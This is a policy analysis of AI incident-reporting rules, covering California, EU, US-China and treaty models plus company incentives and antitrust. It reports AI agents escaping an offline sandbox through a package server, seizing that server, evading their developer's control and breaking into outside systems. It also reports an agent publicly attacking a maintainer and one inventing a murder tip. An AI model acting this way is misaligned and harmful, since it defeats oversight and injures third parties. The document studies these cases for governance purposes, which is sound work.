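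The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. It excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports instead that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

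The hardest requirement is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the breach is too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and this is the best explanation for California's answer. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists the kinds of conduct that could lead to a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The law also requires only increased risk, not an actual catastrophe. However, it sets no baseline for the increase and no method for measuring it, so a company that wants to avoid reporting can easily find a reading that allows it.

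OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is unsurprising because the code names cyberattacks as a type of serious incident with a five-day deadline, so OpenAI didn't have to decide whether its agents were deceptive or how close they had come to a catastrophe.

The Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. The breach would have to count as serious harm to property or as one of the other harms in the definition. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and one of OpenAI's two models was unreleased. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on a real company's servers, even though OpenAI hadn't planned it. OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that the Act required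 one, since a company may well prefer to notify a regulator that might later fine it, even if it isn't sure it has to.

If each rule had been in force and had covered the breach, OpenAI would have faced these deadlines, counted from July 20, when it connected its agents with the attack:

| Rule | Does the breach meet the threshold? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | Doubtful, for the same reasons as in California | July 23 |
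| S. 5601 | Only if it presented an acute national security risk | July 23 |
| EU code | Very probably, as a cyberattack | July 25 |
| California | Officials say no | August 4 |
| October federal practices | Yes, as a control incident | None, because reporting is voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Yes, on any ordinary meaning of "incident" | Immediately |

OpenAI announced the breach publicly on July 21, before any of the dates in the table, so a shorter deadline would have made almost no difference. To produce an earlier report, a law would have needed an earlier trigger, such as the agents' takeover of the package server, which OpenAI discovered on July 5.

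### Broad or narrow triggers?

The breach strengthened the case for broader reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered it. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener is running for Congress partly on this record, so he isn't neutral. But OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has also asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

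Zaheed Kara makes the most systematic case in a GovAI brief published on September 18. Kara notes that several jurisdictions already required incident reports, yet the public learned of the summer's incidents from companies, victims, researchers and a government evaluator. The brief's recommendations address four main gaps.

GovAI wants mandatory reports of near misses. California already receives some early information, because large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But these summaries can leave out individual events. The law also expressly lets the state forward incident reports to the federal government, but doesn't expressly let it forward the summaries. Arnold and Llerena criticise such restrictions because the summaries may be the only place where concerning behaviour below the incident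 threshold appears.

GovAI wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This is a fair criticism of the EU, because the AI Act exempts testing before release. It applies less well to California, whose definition covers internal models and whose reporting form includes a question about internal use. California's rules still miss most internal incidents because nobody gets hurt in them.

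GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but the law doesn't require it to investigate. The state's Attorney General has opened an investigation into the breach, which shows that officials can act without a report. METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent and covered only June 26 to July 13, so it could not examine what OpenAI knew in May. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but these check whether a company follows its own safety framework and the law's other rules. A yearly audit is also a slow way to investigate a single incident.

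GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action. Hugging Face had detailed logs of the attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible when it announced the breach.

GovAI wants developers to plan repairs, authorities to check that the repairs are made, and the whole industry to learn what went wrong. California will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting on January 1, 2027. Illinois's first such report is due two years later, according to the earlier text of its law. Developers whose agents use the same vulnerable server need a warning within days, and yearly totals won't identify the server. The EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry either, according to GovAI.

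The Frontier Model Forum made the opposing case in May, two months before the breach. It wants companies to help write definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm. It argues that companies will interpret vague criteria differently, so nobody will be able to compare their reports. The Forum also worries about trivial reports and about discouraging voluntary sharing, and it points out that a reporting system is no use if the authority lacks the staff to act on the reports.

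The Forum is right about vagueness, but vagueness and breadth are different problems. California's deception category covers very few events, yet lawyers can argue about every part of it. The EU code's category for cyberattacks is broader and much easier to apply. A rule such as "report whenever an agent gains access to a system that its operator did not give it" would be broader still, and an engineer could apply it without a lawyer.

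Arnold and Llerena add that the deception category requires information too early. Someone has to investigate to know whether an agent was deceptive and whether it increased catastrophic risk, but the report is meant to tell the government that there is something to investigate. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or that expose security failures. A company could claim afterwards that it expected almost any event, so they also want regulators to be able to refine the criteria as they learn which events matter.

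Whether governments would receive too many reports depends on what developers must report. The four companies that disclosed cases between July and October disclosed roughly 30 in total. Even if the true number was 80, that is fewer than five reports a week, which a small office could read. There could be far more near misses. If every blocked connection counted, a large developer might have thousands a day, almost all of them harmless mistakes.

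A developer could report each case in which an agent gains unauthorised access, and send regular counts of blocked attempts, with details of the few that came close to causing harm. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies aggregate and anonymise some reports, and accepting a simple notice first if a full report would distract engineers from stopping the damage. They also argue that reporting rules can safely cover more events when each report takes less work. A report in California takes only a few sentences, so there seems to be little reason to require one only after a death or a catastrophe.

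The strongest objection to broad reporting triggers is that they may discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts, as Anthropic did, will find more to report than one that searches none, and may seem less safe as a result. Minimum monitoring rules would reduce the advantage of not searching, and so might a safe harbour, which GovAI wants governments to pilot.

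The takeover of OpenAI's package server shows roughly what a broader trigger could have achieved. Suppose a 72-hour rule had covered any agent that takes administrator control of a system without permission. OpenAI discovered the takeover on July 5, so its report would have been due on July 8, the day before the agents first acted against Hugging Face. To prevent the attack, an official would have had to read the report that day, understand why a message board on a package server was alarming, and persuade OpenAI to stop evaluations it had resumed the day before. OpenAI's leaders had the same facts and did not see their significance. A government office with a few AI specialists might have done better, but only if it expected such reports and had someone on duty to read them.

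## When should an alert reach other countries?

An agent can break into a computer in any country, but under the US state laws, incident reports go only to American authorities. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health data portal, apparently the breach that Australia heard about after 84 days. Someone therefore has to decide which incidents justify warning other countries and who sends the warning.

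### Eight questions in order

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a test that draws on AI law and on fields such as public health and finance. Whoever assesses an incident asks eight questions in this order:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone copy a model's weights, or did a developer lose control? If so, escalate at once.
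4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The assessor chooses between three outcomes, "escalate", "alert" and "discard". "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, and it applies if the answer to question 3 is yes or if harm of at least level 4 spreads across borders. "Alert" means other countries should receive information or help, because of a revealing near miss or a less severe incident that matters across borders. The assessor discards everything else. In practice, "escalate" and "alert" would both start with a warning to another country.

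Question 3 comes early because an alert sent after harm occurs may be too late. World Health Organization rules similarly require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a rule makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that someone has copied its model's weights but not what the thief does with them.

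Question 7 treats irreversible harm separately from severe harm. The assessor checks in turn whether anyone can contain the incident, regain control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. A hospital might recover its database from a backup within a day, but it can't take back patient records that an agent has posted online. The paper's summary of its rules doesn't specify whether irreversible harm alone is enough to escalate an incident.

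A near miss leads to an alert if the same failure could happen elsewhere. In one test case, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was only level 2 or 3, but an attacker could have caused level 4 or 5 harm, so Gomez and colleagues classified the case as an alert. OpenAI's package server would have been a good candidate for an alert in early July, since developers in other countries may well use the same software.

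Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. These results depend heavily on judgement. Two of the escalated cases were the mass production of sexual deepfakes with xAI's chatbot Grok and psychological harm among chatbot users. They say they escalated both because the harm was severe once the individual cases were grouped, but they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of the severity scale. They acknowledge that the scale fits such harms badly and that other assessors might decide differently.

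### Stolen weights and a break-in abroad

Suppose an American developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best model. Question 3 requires immediate escalation, even if nobody has used the copy yet. But if human spies copied the weights, no AI system helped cause the theft, so an assessor who reads question 1 literally would discard the case before reaching question 3. Gomez and colleagues clearly don't intend this. It would be better to ask first whether the incident *involves* an AI system.

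The eight questions also don't settle which countries to tell. Other governments could search data centres on their territory for the copy, or prepare for attacks that use it. But if the developer suspects a foreign government of the theft, alerting it could reveal what the investigators know, so the sender needs to be able to leave that government out.

Suppose the developer's agent guesses a password at a Japanese company and copies some customer records before the developer stops it. The developer plainly lost control if the agent ignored an order to stop, but this is less clear if the agent only went beyond its instructions. In one test case that the paper classifies as loss of control, an agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. That case produced only an alert.

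If the developer didn't lose control, the theft of some customer records would probably fall below level 4. It would still lead to a cross-border alert, which seems right, because the Japanese company won't know to change its passwords until someone tells it. If "loss of control" covered every agent that exceeds its limits, most of the cases that companies disclosed between July and October would require international coordination, including some that did almost no harm. The response therefore depends heavily on the definition of "loss of control", and the developer, which holds most of the evidence, has an interest in a narrow definition.

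### Do the EU and California miss incidents?

Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the same project, that three features of the EU and Californian rules could cause authorities to miss incidents.

The first criticism is that the rules apply only after harm is confirmed. This is true of three of the four incident categories in California's SB 53. Gomez and colleagues understate the problem, because they quote a definition under which stolen weights count if the theft leads to property damage. That definition comes from section 1107, part of the law's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs incident reports requires death or bodily injury. The criticism also fits the EU AI Act, which defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, but it fits the EU's code of practice much less well, because the code covers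 copied weights even if nobody is hurt.

The second is that the rules apply to each incident separately. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from "a single incident". If criminals used one model for a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the total would be twice the law's $1 billion threshold, but no single fraud would come close, so the criticism holds for this category. The EU has no rule for combining incidents either, but it has less need of one because serious harm to one person's health already meets its threshold. Its rules would mainly miss harm that is widespread but mild for each person. Combining incidents is feasible, since EU financial rules already require banks to do it for computer incidents that share a root cause.

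The third criticism is that some legal tests are hard to apply under time pressure. In the EU, an incident can count because it infringes "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The wording supports the criticism here, because an engineer on call at night can't decide that. Gomez and colleagues make the same complaint about "serious harm to a person's health". This is less convincing because a hospital admission would settle many cases, although the developer might never hear of it. California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophe are easier to apply, but so high that they exclude most serious incidents. The EU's financial rules use several lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

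The longer paper adds a fourth problem, harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs associated with conditions such as psychosis or mania. These users live in many countries, so a rule based on cross-border harm would require either a permanent alert or none. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing on a normal rate and raising an alert when the observed rate rises well above it. Companies would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they don't yet do.

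### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced that the two countries would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The governments set up a separate dialogue for officials to discuss the risks and benefits of AI.

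Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the US, spoke before the summit of an emergency hotline and named runaway agents among the main risks, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On November 10, he described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

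The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which a report to a regulator can't do. If an American developer's AI agent got into the network of a Chinese power company, Chinese investigators might reasonably suspect American spies. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

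Experts differ on what the channel is likely to cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The power company's case would meet Triolo's trigger as soon as the agent gained access, but might not meet Chan's until the power went out, when an explanation would be much harder to believe.

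Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't warn others about ones it doesn't know about. But governments could also use the channel to ask questions. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked whether an American developer was responsible, and Washington could have called the few companies capable of running such agents.

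Little progress has been visible since September. On November 17, two days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At the meeting, Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this.

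Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next session of the dialogue on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government appears to have published rules for the incident channel or announced that it is working.

### A proposal for reports within 48 hours

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy proposal, supplies many of the missing details. Each government would report an incident to the other within 48 hours, through secure contact points that already exist. A report is due if an AI system causes any of the following:

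- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour

The report would describe the model, what went wrong, whether the incident is contained, its effects and the planned follow-up. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential and would carry no penalties, because the two governments don't trust each other enough for anything stricter. Developers from both countries would review the reports together. Companies may leave out details, since their competitors would read about their failures.

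The 48-hour deadline runs from the incident itself, but it should run from discovery. In most of the 2026 cases with a known detection lag, the developer took far longer than 48 hours to notice the incident, so the deadline would have passed before anyone could write a report.

The financial threshold is also too low for a channel between rival powers. It is 5,000 times lower than California's, and the harm doesn't have to reach the other country. If an American airline's chatbot gave out $250,000 in mistaken refunds, the proposal would have the United States report it to China. But the theft of a model's weights wouldn't trigger a report until someone used them to cause harm.

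### What the nuclear treaty specifies

Governments already have a treaty for a similar problem. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. It announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which the US and China have joined.

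The treaty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The government must notify the countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which passes the warning on. The first message gives the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. Later messages cover details such as the suspected cause, the amount of material released and the weather forecast. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

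| | US-China channel | 48-hour proposal | Nuclear treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Incidents", with no public definition | Harm above set levels | A release that may cross a border and matter there |
| Deadline | None announced | 48 hours after the incident | "Forthwith" |
| First message | Not announced | Failure, containment, effects and follow-up | Nature, time and location |
| Contacts | Not announced | Existing secure contact points | Named contact points, available at all times |
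| Legal force | Political agreement | Voluntary | Binding |

The treaty still leaves a lot to the reporting government's judgment. It doesn't set a radiation level at which a release becomes significant for another country, so a government that wants to keep quiet can claim that a release was too small to matter abroad. It also doesn't define "forthwith" in hours, and it makes notification of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary.

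A government that hides a nuclear accident risks being caught, because its neighbours have radiation detectors. Other countries have no similar way to detect the theft of model weights, since copying a file emits nothing they could measure. An AI agent's break-in does leave traces in the victim's logs, but these may not show whose agent it was, as Hugging Face found. An AI agreement would therefore depend more than a nuclear one on the reporting government's honesty and on how much its developers tell it.

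The trigger is the part of the treaty most worth copying, because possible effects in another country are enough to require an alert, even before any harm occurs. An AI version could require an alert when an agent has, or may have, entered a foreign system without permission, or when stolen weights may have left the country. This would cover the break-in at the Japanese company but not the airline's refunds.

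An alert also needs a recipient who can act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries as of August 31 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the others, a foreign government's alert might reach an official who has no procedure for finding the affected company and telling it to change its passwords.

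## Why would a company report its own failures?

A company that reports its own incident bears most of the cost, while others get most of the benefit. Suppose six developers run similar agents, and one finds that its agents can get out of an offline test through a package server. Reporting this costs the company 10, counting lawyers' time, bad press and the risk of a lawsuit. Each of its five rivals gains 4, because it can close the same gap before its own agents find it. The rivals gain 20 in total, so the report benefits the group as a whole, but the company that makes it loses 10.

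Reciprocity can fix this. If all six companies report one incident a year, each loses 10 by reporting, gains 5 × 4 = 20 from the others' reports, and ends the year 10 ahead. But a company that stays silent while the others report gains the 20 without losing the 10, so the others need a way to penalize silence, such as excluding any company they catch withholding reports.

Whether the threat of exclusion works depends on how likely the other companies are to catch a member withholding an incident. Suppose a company values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, the following year's at 81%, and so on. Membership from next year onwards is then worth 9 times its yearly net benefit of 10, or 90. Withholding one incident saves 10 and puts that 90 at risk, so the company should report if the chance of exclusion is at least one in nine, or about 11%. If legal protection cut the cost of a report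 from 10 to 2, the yearly net benefit would rise to 18 and membership would be worth 162, so a chance of just over 1% would be enough. With the lower cost, the company saves less by hiding an incident and loses more if the others exclude it. Reciprocity is still necessary, because a company that reports alone loses however small the cost.

Reciprocity also works badly for the companies with the most to report. If a developer has three incidents a year and everyone else in the group has one, it loses 30 and gains 20 by sharing, so it would do better to leave. It may have more incidents to report only because it looks harder for them.

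The model leaves out the possibility that someone else exposes the incident. If exposure would cost the company 30, it should report whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. Legal penalties for silence add to that 30. OpenAI had good reason to expect exposure in July, since Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of its package server. Anthropic had much less reason to expect it over the false murder tip, which carried no name or contact details, but it told the police anyway. It may have worried about leaks from its own staff, or thought that a reputation for candour was worth the bad headlines. The model has no term for reputation, which can favour either reporting or silence, or for the victims and the public, who may gain much more from a warning than rivals do.

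### Lawsuits, trade secrets and embarrassment

Fear of lawsuits is probably the most serious deterrent. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The survey measured intentions, and physicians are not AI companies, but AI companies have reason to share the fear. An honest report on the Hugging Face breach would have to mention that OpenAI's staff had traced a suspicious scan to the agents on June 27 and let the run continue, which someone suing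 OpenAI could use as evidence.

The exemptions from public records requests in California and Illinois don't solve this problem, because they keep incident reports from journalists but don't by themselves stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. The usual remedy is a safe harbour. Without one, firms may fear that their records will be used in court, and Wei and Heim warn that this fear may lead them to deliberately keep fewer. For an AI developer, that could mean deleting the traces it would need to find old incidents.

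Trade secrets are a weaker reason for silence, at least for alerts. The version number of a package server and the request that got through it reveal nothing about how a company trains its models. But a full explanation of why the agents tried to get out may have to describe the tasks and rewards used in training. Developers have been reluctant to share such details, and Wei and Heim think they may be critical for learning from incidents. A company could give that explanation to a body that publishes only the general lesson. Limits on how shared information can be used, like those in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, also help.

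Reporting schemes usually address embarrassment by removing the reporter's name. This works well in an industry with thousands of possible reporters, but if only six companies belong to a scheme, the other five can often guess who had the incident. Even with full anonymity, some people still fear being identified. Embarrassment may shrink as more companies report, since the thirtieth disclosure of a runaway agent attracts less attention than the first. This gives each company a reason to wait until others have reported.

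### Is antitrust law a real obstacle?

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain competition, such as price fixing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver from this law. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS describes it as a narrow waiver for coordinating on safety measures, and reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies question whether it would strengthen the industry's largest players. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

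A warning about a package server helps a rival make its product safer, whereas an agreement to slow down limits what companies produce. OpenAI's view that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no waiver is therefore easy to defend for incident alerts, whether or not it holds for a joint slowdown.

In statements collected in a legal analysis on Mondaq, officials mostly agreed that safety work needs no antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep smaller ones out. His predecessor Lina Khan said there is no AI exemption from existing laws. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that current law has room for coordination on safety and offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern.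 Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

Woodward also alluded to a 2014 FTC and Justice Department statement on cyber threats. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished this from sharing prices, costs, output or strategic plans.

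The same distinction applies to an AI incident. "Agents in our offline test reached the internet through this version of the server" is the kind of technical warning that the 2014 statement addressed. "We're delaying our next model by two months while we fix this" is more sensitive, because it reveals the timing of a release to rivals. "Let's both delay" is a proposal to restrict output. A conversation could easily move from the first to the second, because anyone who receives the warning will want to know what the sender did about it.

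As Mondaq points out, agency guidance only describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law. Private parties and states can still sue, and judges may find the guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it. A developer that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. The department is also reportedly considering new guidance on AI.

Antitrust risk still looks like a weaker reason for companies to stay silent than ordinary liability. The Forum's members have had an agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and antitrust officials who served under Trump and Biden say that genuine safety work is legal. Antitrust concerns may do the most harm by making people hesitate, for example when an engineer wants to warn a competitor on a Saturday and can't reach the company's antitrust lawyer. A template listing what an alert may contain would prevent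 much of this hesitation without a new law.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want a new law anyway. Their bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The bill covers incidents more clearly than the Forum's agreement does, but it would cover a false tip to the police only if the tip amounted to a loss of control.

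According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, the bill would not protect price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts or monopolisation. Companies would bear the burden of proof and would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, describes the exemption as an affirmative defence. A company accused of collusion could still be sued, but the exemption could help it win if it showed that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for security.

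The notice requirement could delay alerts, depending on what it covers. If it covers only joint action, such as two companies blocking the same attacker, a developer could still warn a rival immediately. If sending a warning also counts as coordinated action, the developer would have to notify the federal government first. That would slow down the most urgent kind of sharing, even though the bill is meant to speed sharing up.

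Representative Bob Latta offered a House version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* has one clause for exchanging information in good faith and another for coordinating strategies that reduce security risks through delay. The second clause is much closer to what Ferguson objects to. Anyone who cares mainly about incident alerts would do better to separate the clauses, since the argument over slowdowns could keep both from passing.

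Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already provides one legal route to an antitrust exemption. The president can initiate a voluntary agreement among competitors, which gets a safe harbour if the Attorney General finds that it is necessary for national defence and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably work. President Trump has used this route for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The process normally includes published notices and public meetings, with exceptions for confidentiality. Such an agreement could support a permanent warning system for AI developers, but arranging one after an incident has begun would take far too long.

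### Two laws waiting on Congress

It was still unclear in early December 2026 whether the Banks–Schiff exemption would become law. In mid-September, Bloomberg's unnamed source said that the annual defence bill now included it. The same week, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption may since have been removed. As a separate bill, the exemption went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

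The second law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies liability protection when they voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, or defences against it, with each other and the government. It was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has kept extending it. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. The House-passed defence bill would extend the law through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in a November 1 letter to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk.

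Both measures therefore depend at least partly on a defence bill that is stuck. The Senate failed to open debate on its version in July. On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add provisions to the final text. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that week that the two chambers had not agreed on total defence spending. Government funding runs out on December 11, so another stopgap bill could extend the cyber law again, but no such extension appears to have passed yet. If the defence bill fails, the antitrust exemption's sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

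A lapse wouldn't make it illegal to share technical warnings, but companies would lose a protection their lawyers have relied on for a decade. This would matter most to developers when an agent breaks into another company's computers, because the network addresses and stolen passwords involved are typical cyber threat information. The law offers much less protection for incidents specific to AI. When an agent invents a murder tip, for example, there is no malicious code or stolen password to warn others about.

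### What worked in aviation, and failed on the railways

Advocates of a safe harbour usually point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up in 1975 and gave NASA the job of running it. Pilots, controllers and others can report a mistake or a dangerous situation to NASA, which removes identifying details. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the report to punish anyone. The system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of about 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard of voluntary reporting, and according to research they cite, it uncovered safety information that no other source had.

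Pilots report to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can't take away a pilot's licence. The FAA also involved people from the industry early in the design of the system. The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy these features. It set up a confidential system for reporting close calls on the railways and asked NASA to run that one too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted recipient and a promise of confidentiality are evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

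AI meets some of the conditions that helped in aviation, but misses several important ones:

| Condition in aviation | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| The recipient can't punish the reporter | Partly. NIST, which invites voluntary reports, doesn't regulate developers, but companies send some mandatory reports to authorities that can fine them. |
| The law limits the use of reports in enforcement | Not for voluntary reports in the US. SAFE's draft offers no formal protection either. |
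| Reports are hard to trace to one source | Rarely, because there are so few frontier developers. It could hold for the many companies that deploy agents. |
| The industry helped design the system | Partly. Large technology companies drafted SAFE, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined its alliance by October. |
| Incidents stay within one industry | No. The same model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a police department. |

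Wei and Heim add that competition between AI developers may discourage sharing, and that labour unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, barely exist in AI. They also worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. The FAA's programmes depend on a very collaborative relationship with airlines, and the public might be less comfortable with a similar relationship between the government and AI companies.

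The most important difference from aviation may be who makes the report. In aviation it is often an individual, who doesn't need approval from the airline's lawyers. The incentive problem at the start of this section is much smaller for an employee, because most of the cost of 10 falls on the company. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents getting onto the internet in May could have sent a protected note to an outside body that afternoon, whatever the company decided. The engineer would still need protection from the employer, which might easily guess who wrote the note if the team was small. But a system for individual staff would not depend on six rival companies trusting one another.

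### Voluntary, mandatory or both?

Wei and Heim compared nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with robust reporting regimes, so their comparison is more useful for learning how such systems work than how often they fail, and they didn't assess whether the benefits of reporting would outweigh the drawbacks for AI. They found that few systems try both to teach the industry and to hold companies responsible. These goals conflict because accountability requires penalties, and people speak less freely to someone who may fine them, so the industry learns less.

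The two aims also require reports of different incidents. Laws generally require reports of severe harm, such as a death in a hospital or an aircraft collision. Voluntary systems are better at collecting near misses, which are far more numerous. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that covered only major harm would have missed nearly all the incidents the hospital could have learned from.

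Mandatory reporting can produce a lot of information and change behaviour. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in a central database at the US drug regulator came from manufacturers who were legally required to report. Wei and Heim also cite research which found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where laws made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. This may be because companies took more care of data once they had to report losing it.

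Companies also exploit gaps in these laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also stolen the encryption key and could read the data. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Car manufacturers facing vague rules on safety defects gave regulators misleading answers and denied that defects were safety-related. One manufacturer later recalled cars for the same defects it had denied. An AI developer could likewise argue that it never lost control of its agent because the agent "misunderstood a test".

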